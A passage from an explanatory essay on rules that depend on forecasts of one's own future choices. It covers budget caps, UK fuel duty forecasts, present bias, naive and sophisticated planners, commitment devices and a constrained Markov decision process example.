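# Rules That an Agent Checks Against Forecasts of Its Own Future Choices

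## What it means for a rule to depend on a forecast of one's own choices

Under a forecast-dependent rule, whether a present act is acceptable depends on what someone expects the agent to do later. The name is a working label, because economists, planning theorists, psychologists, ethicists and decision theorists have all studied such rules but have no common word for them. Everyday examples include a monthly budget, a diet, and a resolution to finish a thesis by June that doesn't require work this afternoon.

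An ordinary rule judges only the present act. "Spend no more than 100 in any week" is ordinary because the receipts at the end of each week show whether the spender kept it. But under the rule "Spend no more than 400 over four weeks", spending 160 in the first week neither keeps the rule nor breaks it. Whether the spender keeps the rule depends on the continuation, meaning the sequence of choices that follows the present act. The spender makes those choices too, so anyone who wants a verdict in week 1 has to forecast what the person asking for permission will do.

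### Can, plan and will

A check can take the agent's future choices into account in at least three ways. The "can" test checks whether the agent could still keep the rule from this point on. The "plan" test checks whether the agent intends a course of action that would keep it. The "will" test checks whether the agent is likely to keep it, given the evidence.

The can test is the most lenient, because anyone who will comply, or who has a workable plan to comply, can comply. A person can pass either the plan test or the will test and fail the other. One person sincerely means to save and never does, while another has no plan but stays under the cap out of habit. The two tests are still connected. Many philosophers think it irrational to intend something outright while believing that one probably won't do it, an assumption that Stephen White examines at length in *Self-Prediction In Practical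 Reasoning*. If they are right, someone who honestly expects to fail cannot pass the plan test either, and the easiest way to keep passing it is to avoid examining one's own record closely.

The choice between can and will resembles a long-running dispute in ethics. Possibilists hold that what one ought to do now depends on the best one could do over time, regardless of what one would actually do. Actualists hold that it depends on what one would do later.

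### A cap of 400 over four weeks

Suppose a spender may spend now only if the forecast total stays within the cap of 400. If S is what she has already spent, x is this week's spending and F is her forecast of spending in all the remaining weeks, the check is S + x + F ≤ 400.

In week 1 she spends 160 and forecasts 80 for each of the remaining three weeks, for a total of 400. In week 2 she spends another 160 and lowers her forecast to 40 for each of the remaining two weeks, so the total is still 400. In week 3 she spends 80 and forecasts 0 for week 4, which again gives 400, so every check has passed. In week 4 she spends 80, which brings her total to 480.

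The table shows the result of each test for each week, assuming that she means what she forecasts. The will test appears twice, once with her own forecast and once with an accurate one.

| Week | Spent | Running total | Her forecast for the rest | Can | Plan | Will (her forecast) | Will (accurate forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 160 | 80 + 80 + 80 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
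| 2 | 160 | 320 | 40 + 40 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 3 | 80 | 400 | 0 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 4 | 80 | 480 | none left | fail | fail | fail | fail |

She passes the can test for three weeks because she could always spend nothing from then on. Under that assumption, the test amounts to keeping a running total and stopping when the money is gone. A more realistic version would include spending she cannot avoid. If food costs her at least 40 a week, she still passes in week 2, because 320 plus 80 is exactly 400, but fails in week 3, because 400 plus another 40 is over budget.

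Her own forecasts always satisfy the rule because F is the only number in the sum that she is free to choose, and each week she sets it to fill the gap between her spending and the cap. To meet these forecasts, she would have to limit her spending to 80 a week, then 40, then nothing, but always in weeks that have not come yet.

Later defection is failing to make the choices whose forecast made an earlier act permissible. Here it begins in week 2, when she spends 160 instead of the 80 she had forecast. The check doesn't detect this because it keeps no record of earlier forecasts and uses only the new one, 40 and 40.

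With an accurate forecast, she would have failed the test in week 1, but nobody has one that early. By week 2 there is a little evidence, because she has just spent double what she predicted. A forecaster who doubled her next prediction would expect 80 and 80, for a total of 480, which is what happens. Doubling changes nothing in week 3, when her forecast is zero. So the will test is only as strict as the person who does the forecasting, and it matters a good deal whether that person is the spender.

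### A tax rise that governments plan and cancel

The British government provided a much larger example in March 2024, when it had a fiscal rule that required debt to be falling as a share of the economy within a few years. Its spending plans met the rule, but Public Finance's *OBR* (2024) reported that this largely relied on a future rise in fuel duty, which one leading economist called "pie in the sky".

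The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official forecasts, must apply the plan test and include the planned rise. According to its *Fuel duties* (2025), Parliament requires the forecasts to rest on the government's stated policies and consider no alternatives. The stated policy is that fuel duty will rise with inflation, but governments have cancelled or postponed the rise at most Budgets and Autumn Statements since 2010, and the headline rate has not gone up since 2011. Economists at the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) wrote that the policy "stretches credulity to breaking point", and that predictable freezes are worse than an open policy of not raising the duty with inflation.

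Parliament also requires the OBR to note risks to its forecast, so something like the will test appears alongside the forecast. In November 2025, the government planned to reverse a temporary 5p cut in fuel duty in stages by March 2027 and then resume yearly rises. The OBR estimated that if the government kept the rate where it was, the duty would raise an average of £3.6 billion a year less than planned between 2027-28 and 2030-31. In October 2026, *Budget 2026* (Lyon, 2026) reported that John Healey had frozen the duty for a fifteenth consecutive year and extended the 5p cut.

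Many people make a government's spending decisions. Ministers and parties changed over those years, and each could say that the broken forecast was somebody else's. But the structure is the same as in the four-week budget, except that the law keeps the plan test in force after the record has made the plan hard to believe.

### Why the later choice differs from the plan

In week 1, the spender may sincerely want to spend 80 a week from then on, and in week 2 want something else. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency, meaning that the plan an agent judges best now is not the one she will judge best when the time comes to carry it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a woman who wants a decent retirement. As each chance to save approaches, she prefers to spend the money on one more trivial indulgence before she cuts back.

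A common explanation is present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate costs and benefits over all later ones. Economists represent it with β, a number below 1 that multiplies the value of everything that is not immediate. A person who prefers a larger, later reward when both rewards are far off can therefore switch to the smaller one when it becomes immediate.

What a person with present bias does depends on whether she knows she has it. A naive agent wrongly expects her later selves to follow her present plan, while a sophisticated agent correctly forecasts her later choices and picks the best present act given them. Collins points out in *Sophisticated present bias* that two people can be equally impatient and equally biased towards the present and still decide differently, because they reason differently about what they will do next. The spender in the example behaves like a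 naive agent who learns nothing from week to week. A sophisticated spender would see in week 1 that spending 160 now leads to 480 in the end, and would compare that with the result of spending less in the first week. She might still overspend despite knowing her bias, if every available first step led to a bad continuation.

An agent can do better in two well-known ways. The first is to be resolute, which means carrying out an adopted plan even when a fresh choice would favour leaving it. If she planned to spend 80 in week 2, she spends 80, although by then she would rather spend 160. Several philosophers, including Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, have argued that some such steadfastness is part of rationality. The second, for agents who lack this resolve, is precommitment, which means acting now to remove or penalise one's own later options. Odysseus had his crew tie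 him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. The woman saving for retirement could join a payroll scheme that pays into her pension automatically, penalises withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. The spender could hand 240 to a friend in week 1, to be paid back at 80 a week. Precommitment changes the forecast by changing what the agent is able to do, so the forecast no longer rests on her good intentions.

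### Two kinds of self-licensing

Self-licensing means treating a fact or forecast about one's own conduct as permission to do something one would otherwise rule out. When a rule depends on a forecast, an agent can treat either a hopeful or a gloomy forecast as permission.

The hopeful form is "I will comply later, so this is allowed." This is the reasoning behind the first three weeks of the budget, and some evidence suggests that people's forecasts in such cases are too optimistic. Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, offered 66 women a choice of magazines in two successive weeks, some highbrow (such as *The Economist*) and some lowbrow. One group predicted what they would want the following week, and 67% predicted a highbrow magazine. The other group made no prediction and chose when the week came, and 36% chose a highbrow magazine. Since these were different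 people, the experiment does not show any individual breaking her own forecast, but a gap that large between two randomly assigned groups is hard to explain except by optimism.

The pessimistic form is "I will fail anyway, so this is allowed." Suppose that at the start of week 3, the spender has already spent 320 and expects to spend 80 in week 4 whatever happens. She concludes that the cap is almost certain to be broken and spends 200 on a coat, which brings her total to 600 after week 4. In one of White's examples, a man whose doctor has put him on a strict diet eats the extra-cheese pizza at lunch because he doubts he would have kept to the diet for long anyway.

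Better forecasting helps with the hopeful form, because the permission disappears once the spender sees that she will not cut back. It doesn't help with the gloomy form, because the dieter's forecast may already be right. The will test is also little help to him. If he is going to fail whatever he eats today, neither the salad nor the pizza passes the test, so it gives him no reason to choose one over the other. A rule for agents who expect to fail must also specify which failure is better, and whether the expectation may count in favour of the pizza at all.

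Psychologists mostly use the word "self-licensing" differently, to mean permission that people draw from past good deeds. *Moral Self-Licensing* (Merritt, Effron and Monin, 2010) defines it that way. In one experiment it reviews, participants who had first had the chance to pick a Black candidate for a consulting job were more willing than a control group to say that a post in a racially hostile police force suited a White officer better. The review also mentions expected future choices as a variant. *Prospective moral licensing* (Cascio and Plant, 2015) examined that variant in four studies, where participants who anticipated giving blood or helping at a fundraiser then made decisions or expressed attitudes that could show racial bias. Cascio and Plant wrote that people "gain moral credits for actions they anticipate doing" (quoted in Pacific Standard's *Planning to Do Good Tomorrow Gives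 Us Permission to Be Bad Today*).

This connection is looser than the one in the budget. Giving blood next week does not make a biased decision less biased, whereas spending nothing in week 4 would bring the spender's total down to 400. Her hopeful reasoning is therefore valid, and the problem is its premise that she will spend nothing that week.

### A forecast the forecaster can falsify

The spender can influence whether that premise comes true, whereas someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has no influence on the rain. When week 2 comes, she can make her forecast of 80 true by spending 80, or false by spending 160. The forecast also affects its own chances of coming true. Believing that she will be frugal later frees her to spend 160 now, which makes the later frugality harder. If she instead believes that she will exceed the cap anyway, she has less reason to hold back and is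 more likely to exceed it.

White opens with the example of a friend who has come into a large sum of money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track. The friend agrees that saving it would be better, but insists that he is only predicting and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. Even if the prediction is sound, he is wrong to speculate about a matter that is his to decide. The philosopher Berislav Marušić calls this epistemic evasion, which means using evidence to settle a question that one should settle by weighing reasons for and against the act.

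If Marušić's objection held everywhere, no one could properly apply the will test to herself. White answers that a decision made now often cannot settle the later choice. The spender can resolve in week 1 to spend nothing in week 4, but she will be free to drop the resolution then, and she may have good evidence that she will. She can admit this and still accept that the week-4 choice will be hers and that she will be to blame for it. White grants Marušić that a person who cannot rely on her own decisions falls short of an ideal of responsible agency, but treats that shortcoming as a further problem she has to face when she decides what to spend in week 1, not as a reason to ignore the evidence.

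## The worker who puts off a task: naive, sophisticated and committed planners

Economists often study self-forecasting using the example of a worker who has an unpleasant task and a deadline. She may put the task off as long as doing it later is better than doing it now. Whether later is better depends on when she will actually do it, which she can't settle today. She can only decide whether to work this week, and if she doesn't, she will face the same choice next week, when she may judge it differently.

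### Why a good plan stops looking good

The economist Robert Strotz opened the subject with *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He imagined someone with a fixed stock of goods to consume over several years, who picks the plan that looks best today and is free to pick again later. Her tastes and means turn out just as she expected, yet Strotz concluded that in general she would not keep to the plan.

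The trouble comes from how she weights years by their distance from the present. She gives the current year the weight λ(0), next year λ(1) and the year after λ(2). In 1956 she decides how to divide her goods between 1957 and 1958, using the weights λ(1) and λ(2). When 1957 arrives, the same two years have the weights λ(0) and λ(1). She will confirm her earlier division only if λ(2)/λ(1) equals λ(1)/λ(0). The same must hold for every pair of neighbouring years, so each weight must be the same fraction k of the one before it. With λ(0) set to 1, that gives λ(t) = kᵗ, which is exponential discounting. Under any other curve, the relative weight of two dates changes as they come closer, so a plan that was best when she made it may no longer seem best to her.

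O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) gives the example of an unpleasant job that takes seven hours on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. Asked on 1 February, nearly everyone would choose 1 April. When that day came, most people would be tempted to put the job off until 15 April.

Strotz's result concerns weights that depend only on how far away a date is. Someone may also care more about a particular date, such as a birthday on which she means to drink champagne. This doesn't disrupt her plans, because the birthday's importance relative to other dates stays the same as it approaches. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, shows that a planner keeps to her plan exactly when the weight she gives at date t to date s has the form σ(s)/σ(t), which keeps the relative weight of any two future dates constant. Exponential discounting is the only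 curve based on distance alone that meets this condition.

### Strotz's two remedies

Strotz thought that a planner who notices that she keeps abandoning her plans can do one of two things, the first of which is precommitment. His examples include insurance policies and Christmas clubs, savings schemes with returns so low that they are hard to justify as investments. He chose to receive his own salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, even though he lost interest by doing so. He expected people to regret such arrangements later, because otherwise they would not have needed them.

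Strotz found it more puzzling that people don't bind themselves more often. He attributed this to uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know what she will want or what opportunities will come up has good reason to keep her options open, and will even pay to do so.

The second remedy, for a person who cannot bind herself, is consistent planning. She rejects every plan that she would later drop and looks for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". Her future disobedience limits what she can have, just as her income does. In the terms of the four-week budget, she applies the will test to whole plans, with an accurate forecast, before she takes the first step.

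Strotz calculated the consistent plan incorrectly. He let the planner rearrange her consumption within a very short interval while holding fixed the amount she would leave for later. This ignores how she would respond later if she left herself a little more or less, which a sophisticated planner has to consider. According to Tyson, Robert Pollak pointed out a defect in the analysis in 1968, and correcting it led to a long debate about what counts as a solution.

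### The β-δ formula and the game between selves

Most later work uses a simple form of present bias that Edmund Phelps and Pollak introduced in 1968. If u is the enjoyment or discomfort of each period, the person at time t wants to maximise

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …).

Here δ is the ordinary exponential discount factor, and β is the present-bias factor. In Strotz's notation, the weights on successive periods, starting now, are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³. The step from now to the next period multiplies the weight by βδ, and each later step multiplies it by δ.

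This accounts for the working hours in April. If δ is 1, then on 1 February the worker compares 7β with 8β, because both jobs lie in the future, and always prefers the seven hours. On 1 April the worker compares 7 with 8β, and postpones if β is below 7/8.

To predict what the worker will do, economists model her as a series of players, usually called selves, one for each date. Each self makes one decision and cares about later periods, but cannot dictate what later selves choose. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, attribute this approach to Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari, who in 1973 looked for equilibria of the game between these selves, meaning sets of choices in which no self wants to change its own choice given what the others do.

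With a fixed last week and a short list of options, anyone can solve the game by working backward. They start with what the last self will do, then work out what the self before her will do given that choice, and so on back to the present. This always gives one answer unless a self has two or more options tied for best.

A sophisticated planner may have no best plan when the options form a continuum, as with amounts of money. Suppose her later self will switch from saving to splurging once her inheritance reaches some threshold. The present self may then want to leave the largest amount below the threshold, but no such amount exists. Gul and Pesendorfer proved that this kind of problem is hard to avoid. With continuous amounts and more than three periods, the β-δ model is incompatible with a fairly natural assumption, roughly that the agent can always find two nearly identical plans of which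 she prefers one and would carry out the other.

An endless horizon creates another difficulty, since there is no last self to start from. Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes*, note that there may then be no solution in which each self makes a definite choice. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, a solution does exist if the selves may choose at random with fixed probabilities. So even for a perfect forecaster, the instruction to forecast oneself accurately and then choose the best act does not always identify a single act. The four-week examples below avoid this problem because they have a last week and two options at a time.

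### A report due in four weeks

In O'Donoghue and Rabin's best-known example, a worker must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The films get better each week, so her loss from missing one rises from 3 to 5, 8 and then 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever she writes it, so only the loss affects which Saturday she chooses. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, she counts a loss in full on the day and at half its value from any earlier week.

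A worker without present bias compares 3, 5, 8 and 13 directly and writes the report in week 1. The naive and sophisticated workers both have β = 1/2 and differ only in their forecasts.

| Week | Cost of writing now | Naive: expected date if she waits, and its cost as seen now | Naive choice | Sophisticated: true date if she waits, and its cost as seen now | Sophisticated choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
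| 1 | 3 | week 2, ½ × 5 = 2.5 | wait | week 2, ½ × 5 = 2.5 | wait |
| 2 | 5 | week 3, ½ × 8 = 4 | wait | week 4, ½ × 13 = 6.5 | write |
| 3 | 8 | week 4, ½ × 13 = 6.5 | wait | week 4, ½ × 13 = 6.5 | would wait |
| 4 | 13 | none left | write | none left | would write |

The naive worker writes in week 4 and misses the best film, without ever deciding to do that. In week 1 she decides to write in week 2, and in week 2 she decides to write in week 3. Each delay would be sensible if the forecast behind it were true, but the first two forecasts are false. This is the hopeful kind of self-licensing from the four-week budget, with a due date instead of a cap.

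The sophisticated worker has to reason backward from the last week. She sees that in week 3 she would wait, because 6.5 is less than 8. Waiting in week 2 would therefore mean writing in week 4, and the 13 for that week, which counts as 6.5 in week 2, is worse than 5 right away. So she would write in week 2. Knowing this, she waits in week 1, because 2.5 is less than 3.

Both workers put off the report in week 1 because they forecast that they will write it in week 2, but only one of them is right. Because nothing in week 1 distinguishes them, a supervisor who wanted to know which delay was safe would have to ask what each worker expects to happen in week 3.

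Neither the sophisticated worker nor the naive one would seek a precommitment device in this example. The sophisticated worker will write in week 2, which is the date she would choose in week 1 if she could fix it. The naive worker would gain much from a fixed date, but she sees no need for one because she already expects to write in week 2.

### One free film in four weeks

Suppose the same person has a coupon for one film and no money for any other. The numbers 3, 5, 8 and 13 are now rewards, and she enjoys whichever one she takes on the day she takes it. Without present bias, she would wait until week 4 and take 13.

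| Week | Value of going now | Naive: expected film if she waits, as seen now | Naive choice | Sophisticated: true film if she waits, as seen now | Sophisticated choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | week 4, ½ × 13 = 6.5 | wait | week 2, ½ × 5 = 2.5 | go |
| 2 | 5 | week 4, ½ × 13 = 6.5 | wait | week 3, ½ × 8 = 4 | would go |
| 3 | 8 | week 4, ½ × 13 = 6.5 | go | week 4, ½ × 13 = 6.5 | would go |
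| 4 | 13 | none left | would go | none left | would go |

The naive filmgoer waits for two weeks because she wrongly believes she will hold out for the best film. In week 3 she gives in and gets 8. The sophisticated filmgoer knows she would give in during week 3, so she would go in week 2 instead. Foreseeing this, she goes in week 1 and sees the worst of the four films.

Her reasoning is the gloomy kind of self-licensing, "I will give in next week anyway, so I may as well give in now", and every step of it is correct. But it depends only on what she expects to do in week 3, when she would choose 8 now over 13 a week later. If she could be sure of waiting in week 3, she would also wait in the first two weeks, because 6.5 is more than the 3 she could have in week 1 or the 5 she could have in week 2. A friend who kept the coupon for that one Saturday would be enough to get her the best film,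 and a resolute agent could get it without the friend's help.

In both examples the sophisticated person acts earlier than the naive one. O'Donoghue and Rabin proved that she never acts later than the naive person when the activity is done exactly once. She is correctly pessimistic about her own future choices, so waiting looks worse to her. This helps her when she is tempted to wait and hurts her when she is tempted to act too soon.

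It is debatable which outcome is "better" for a person who disagrees with herself over time. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge from an imaginary week before the first, when she has no decision to make and weighs all later weeks equally. In *Who Are I*, He and Zhou (2021) doubt that anyone can rank naive, sophisticated and committed planners in general, because there is no common standard for comparing them. The choice of standard matters little in the film example, because even the biased filmgoer in week 1 values the naive outcome at 4 (half of 8) and the sophisticated outcome at only 3.

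### When awareness overshoots or changes nothing

Sophistication can also lead to working too early. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a student has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper will be worth 12 if she writes it on Friday evening and 18 if she writes it on Saturday or Sunday. The televised sport she would miss is worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. The net values are 9, 10 and 5, so Saturday is best. But with β = 1/2, on Saturday she would put the paper off until Sunday. She foresees this on Friday, and writes the paper then because writing now is worth 6 − 3 = 3 to her and writing on Sunday is worth 5/2 = 2.5.

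Having more to do can change the result again. Suppose films worth 6, 11 and 21 are showing on three successive Saturdays. With one coupon, the sophisticated filmgoer goes in week 1. With two coupons and a limit of one film a week, she foresees that if she used one in week 1, she would use the other in week 2 and miss the best film. She skips week 1 as a precommitment, since she must then use the coupons in weeks 2 and 3, and gets a total of 32. A naive filmgoer with two coupons goes in week 1, intending to save the other for the best film, but uses it in week 2 and gets only 17.

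In a third kind of case, the forecast makes no difference. Pollak showed that this happens when a person divides a fixed sum over time and has logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of what she spends in a period adds the same satisfaction. If she has 600 to spend over three weeks and β = 1/2, the naive spender uses 300 in week 1 and plans to spend 150 in each of the other two weeks. In week 2 she spends 200, which leaves 100. The sophisticated spender foresees the 200 and the 100 but still spends 300 in week 1, because with logarithmic utility the later split doesn't affect how much an extra unit of remaining money is worth to her now.

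### How much a small bias can cost

A β of 1/2 is a severe bias. With a mild bias, one bad decision does little harm, and the total harm depends on how many such decisions the worker makes in a row. Suppose β = 0.9 and a task takes 1 unit of effort in week 1 and 10% more each week until the deadline in week 25. Each week, the naive worker weighs doing the task next week at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times the effort of doing it now, so she waits. She waits 24 times, and by then the task takes 9.85 units of effort. The sophisticated worker foresees that if she waited, she would put the task off again the next week, so she does it in week 1.

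With rewards that grow at the same rate, the results reverse and the naive person does better. He waits until week 24 and gets 8.95, missing the best reward by one week. The sophisticated person works backwards from the end, finds that she would take the reward in every week, and so takes 1 in the first. O'Donoghue and Rabin proved more generally that if costs and rewards are limited in size, the worst possible loss approaches zero as β approaches 1 for sophisticated people facing immediate costs and for naive people facing immediate rewards. In the other two cases, any bias, however small, can lead to a loss about as large as the limits allow if there are enough weeks.

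The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren extended this from a sequence of weeks to projects with any structure. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2017) describes a project as a network of points joined by one-way links, each requiring some effort, which the agent must follow from start to goal. At every point she multiplies the effort of the next link by b, which corresponds to 1/β, and counts later links at their true effort. A naive agent expects to take the route that requires the least effort from the next point on. When she gets there, she multiplies the effort of the next link again and may choose a different route.

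Kleinberg and Oren proved in 2014 that the naive agent's total effort can exceed that of the easiest route by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the network. This can happen in networks like the 25-week task, where every week offers an effortless link to the next week and a laborious link to the finish. They also proved that any network with an exponentially large gap must contain a long version of this pattern. So a manager who wants to protect naive workers can look for long chains of chances to postpone the same job and break them up with intermediate deadlines.

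A sophisticated agent who has to finish never spends more than b times the effort of the easiest route. The proof works backwards. Suppose the limit holds from every later point. If she now took the first link of the easiest route, she would count that link at b times its true effort, and the rest would take at most b times the least effort possible from there. This option therefore looks to her like at most b times the effort of the whole easiest route. Whatever she chooses looks at least as good, and its true effort is no higher than it looks. In this report's example, b is 2 and the easiest route takes 3 units of effort, so the limit is 6. The sophisticated worker spent 5 and the naive one 13.

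### Whether experience makes a naive planner sophisticated

A naive worker who misses the best film every month might learn from her experience. Hu and Zhou (2024) modeled this kind of learning in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*. After each round, the worker observes how she behaved, assumes that her later selves will behave that way again, and chooses her best action given that assumption. They proved that with T + 1 decision dates, she becomes fully sophisticated after at most T − 1 rounds.

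For the four-week report the limit is two rounds. In the first round the worker delays until week 4. In the second, she expects that waiting in week 1 would again lead to a cost of 13, which looks like 6.5, so she writes the report in week 1 at a cost of 3. This is the best date, and she chooses it because her forecast is now too pessimistic. In the third round she realises that she would write it in week 2 if she waited, so she puts the report off until then. With the film coupon, learning makes the outcome worse every time, and she sees films worth 8, then 5, then 3 in successive rounds.

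Hu and Zhou's learner knows what she would do at every date, including dates she doesn't reach. Real people see only what they did, and they may not use what they know. O'Donoghue and Rabin mention the familiar experience of knowing that one is always too optimistic about finishing projects and still being too optimistic about the current one.

### Do people forecast themselves well?

Any experiment on these planners must account for people's ability to make their own forecasts come true. Paying participants for accurate predictions gives them a reason to do what they predicted. A participant who knows she is weak-willed may even use the payment as a precommitment device, predicting hard work so that she has to work hard to collect the money.

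In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019), Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin had about 100 students choose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, sometimes for the same day and sometimes for a later date. The students also predicted what they would choose when the later date came. They chose less work for the same day than for later, which corresponded to a β of roughly 0.8, but showed almost no awareness of this tendency in their predictions. Augenblick and Rabin varied the payment for accurate predictions, and Toussaert reports in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices* (2018) that they found no evidence that its size affected the predictions. The design is strong because it compares people's predictions with their own choices and uses work instead of money, which people can save or borrow. But the tasks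 were new to the students, and people may be better at predicting their choices about tasks they face every week.

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), by Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier, examines three years of records on 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members on a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average and paid over $17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit. They also took more than two months on average to cancel after their last visit. Cancelling is a small task that requires immediate effort and has no deadline, so it is easy to put off.

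The overpayment alone does not prove that members misjudged themselves. Someone who knows she is lazy might deliberately choose a flat fee so that each visit is free. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example of a membership choice in which a yoga class is worth 19 later. A basic membership costs 1 now and 12 in effort and fees on the day, and a deluxe one costs 4 now and 10 on the day. Let b, the factor by which a buyer multiplies immediate costs, be 2. A naive buyer takes the basic membership because its total cost looks like 2 + 12 = 14. On the day, the 12 looks like 24, which is more than the class is worth, and she stays at home. A sophisticated buyer sees that she would skip the class with either membership, since even the deluxe one's 10 would look like 20 on the day, and buys neither.

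Suppose she also hates to waste money, and giving up feels like losing half of what she has already spent. With the deluxe membership, going to the class would feel like a loss of 1 and staying at home like a loss of 2, so she would go. The sophisticated buyer therefore pays for the more expensive membership, because her dislike of wasting the extra money makes her forecast of attending true.

The gym records are evidence against commitment as the main explanation, because the members who were supposedly binding themselves still seldom went. In a small separate survey by DellaVigna and Malmendier, gym members expected to go about 9.5 times a month, more than double the average in the records. Overoptimistic forecasts explain both the choice of contract and the low attendance. But the members had chosen their own contracts, and some may have had other reasons for their choice, such as a dislike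 of paying at the door.

### Do people want to be bound?

In the β-δ model, only a person who expects to give in has a reason to bind herself. Researchers have therefore often treated demand for commitment as a sign of sophistication. Toussaert tested this link with 120 participants at New York University. They had to watch a changing number on a screen for about 45 minutes and were prompted five times, earning $2 for each correct answer. The temptation was a sensational true story by somebody in the room, and reading it meant giving up payment for one of the prompts.

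Participants ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and a free choice during the task. A computer then assigned the arrangements partly at random, and half the time it gave a participant the free choice regardless of her ranking. This let Toussaert observe how people who asked to be restricted behave when they are not, which is hard to do outside a laboratory.

Of the 120 participants, 43 ranked no access first, the free choice second and guaranteed access last. Toussaert put the share with this pattern at between 23% and 36%, depending on how strictly she counted people who would give up neither money nor time for the option they ranked higher. Nearly all participants with this pattern predicted that they would resist the story, and only one of those given the choice read it. Among the other participants with a free choice, more than 20% read it. The standard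 β-δ model predicts that someone who wants to be bound ranks no access first and treats a free choice as no better than guaranteed access, because she expects to give in. Only 2.5% of the sample gave this ranking.

So people can want to remove a temptation while correctly expecting to resist it, perhaps because resisting is tiring. Participants who had the choice did somewhat worse on the task, which fits that explanation. The result shows that a request for commitment is poor evidence that someone expects to give in. However, a story worth $2 is a weak temptation, and the result does not show how often people bind themselves against drink or debt to avoid the effort of resisting.

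Demand for commitment may also be weak. Toussaert cites an experiment by Augenblick and colleagues (2015) in which 59% of participants chose commitment when it was free, but almost none did when it cost $0.25. In field studies of commitment contracts, where a person accepts a penalty for missing her own goal, typically 10% to 30% of those offered a contract accept it.

Some of these contracts work well for the people who want them. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) surveyed 1,777 current or former clients of a Philippine bank and offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a goal they had set. Of those 710, 202 opened one. After a year, average savings at the bank had risen by about 80% among everyone offered the account, relative to a control group. Because the offer was random, the rise can't be due to better savers choosing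 the account. We can't tell from this figure whether the savers had correctly forecast their own behavior, or whether some simply wanted to keep money away from relatives.

A contract with a penalty is riskier. Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020) reports a field experiment with low-income savers, also in the Philippines, in which 55% of those who took up a commitment savings product defaulted and lost money. John found that default was especially common among people who knew they lacked self-control but underestimated how much.

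Partial awareness can be worse than none. Suppose that skipping a payment brings a saver an immediate benefit of 10 and a later loss of 12. Her true β is 1/2, so skipping is worth 10 − 6 = 4 to her on the day, and only an immediate penalty above 4 would stop her. She believes that her β is 3/4, so she expects skipping to be worth only 10 − 9 = 1 and signs a contract with a penalty of 2. She then skips the payment and pays the penalty as well. A fully naive saver would not have signed, and would have lost only the 12. A fully sophisticated saver would have asked for a penalty of 5, which would have stopped her from skipping.

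In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera and colleagues tested more directly who signs such contracts, using an experiment with 1,248 gym members. Many took a contract that penalised them for going too seldom, and attendance rose. But about half of those who took it also accepted a contract that penalised them for going too often. It is hard to see both as sensible precautions for the same person, so some participants probably agreed to whatever was offered or found the value of a contract difficult to judge. Take-up had little connection with how present-biased people were or believed themselves to be, and information that made participants more aware of their bias reduced demand for the contracts.

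Softer commitment devices don't penalize people for wrongly forecasting their own behavior. In a trial of HIV testing among high-risk men in Malawi, Laura Derksen and colleagues (2025) offered some participants an ordinary clinic appointment and others a contract that took a deposit from them if they didn't come. Many of the men who chose the contract lost their deposits. The appointments, which cost nothing to miss, more than doubled the rate of testing.

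## A planner with a risk limit: Haviv's example and its repairs

The worker with the report drops her plan because she gives immediate costs more weight than later ones. A planner without this bias may also drop her plan if she has to keep some risk under a limit and checks the limit again along the way.

The usual model for such a planner is the constrained Markov decision process. At every step the world is in one of several states and the planner picks an action. The state and the action determine her reward for that step and the probability of each next state. A policy is a set of instructions for what to do in every state. Some states are bad, such as those in which a machine is broken. She wants the highest average reward that keeps the expected share of time she spends in bad states under a limit.

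A planner without a risk limit never has reason to revise the best policy, because it remains the best from every state it leads to. This is Bellman's principle of optimality. Moshe Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that the principle can fail when there is a limit.

### One limit, two verdicts

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) sets out Haviv's example in full. The limit on the frequency of bad states is 0.125. The planner starts at state x, where she has no choice to make. Half the time, she moves by chance into a branch with no reward and a bad-state frequency of 0.2. Otherwise she moves to state y, where she must choose between two actions. Action a gives a reward of 10 per step with a bad-state frequency of at most 0.05, and action b gives a reward of 20 per step with a frequency of 0.1.

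From x, a plan to choose b has an expected frequency of 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15, which is over the limit. A plan to choose a gives at most 0.125, so only that plan complies. Suppose she then reaches y and checks the same limit again. She can no longer end up in the bad branch, and 0.1 is below 0.125, so she takes b. Her plan and her action each complied when she checked them, but the policy she carried out has an expected frequency of 0.15.

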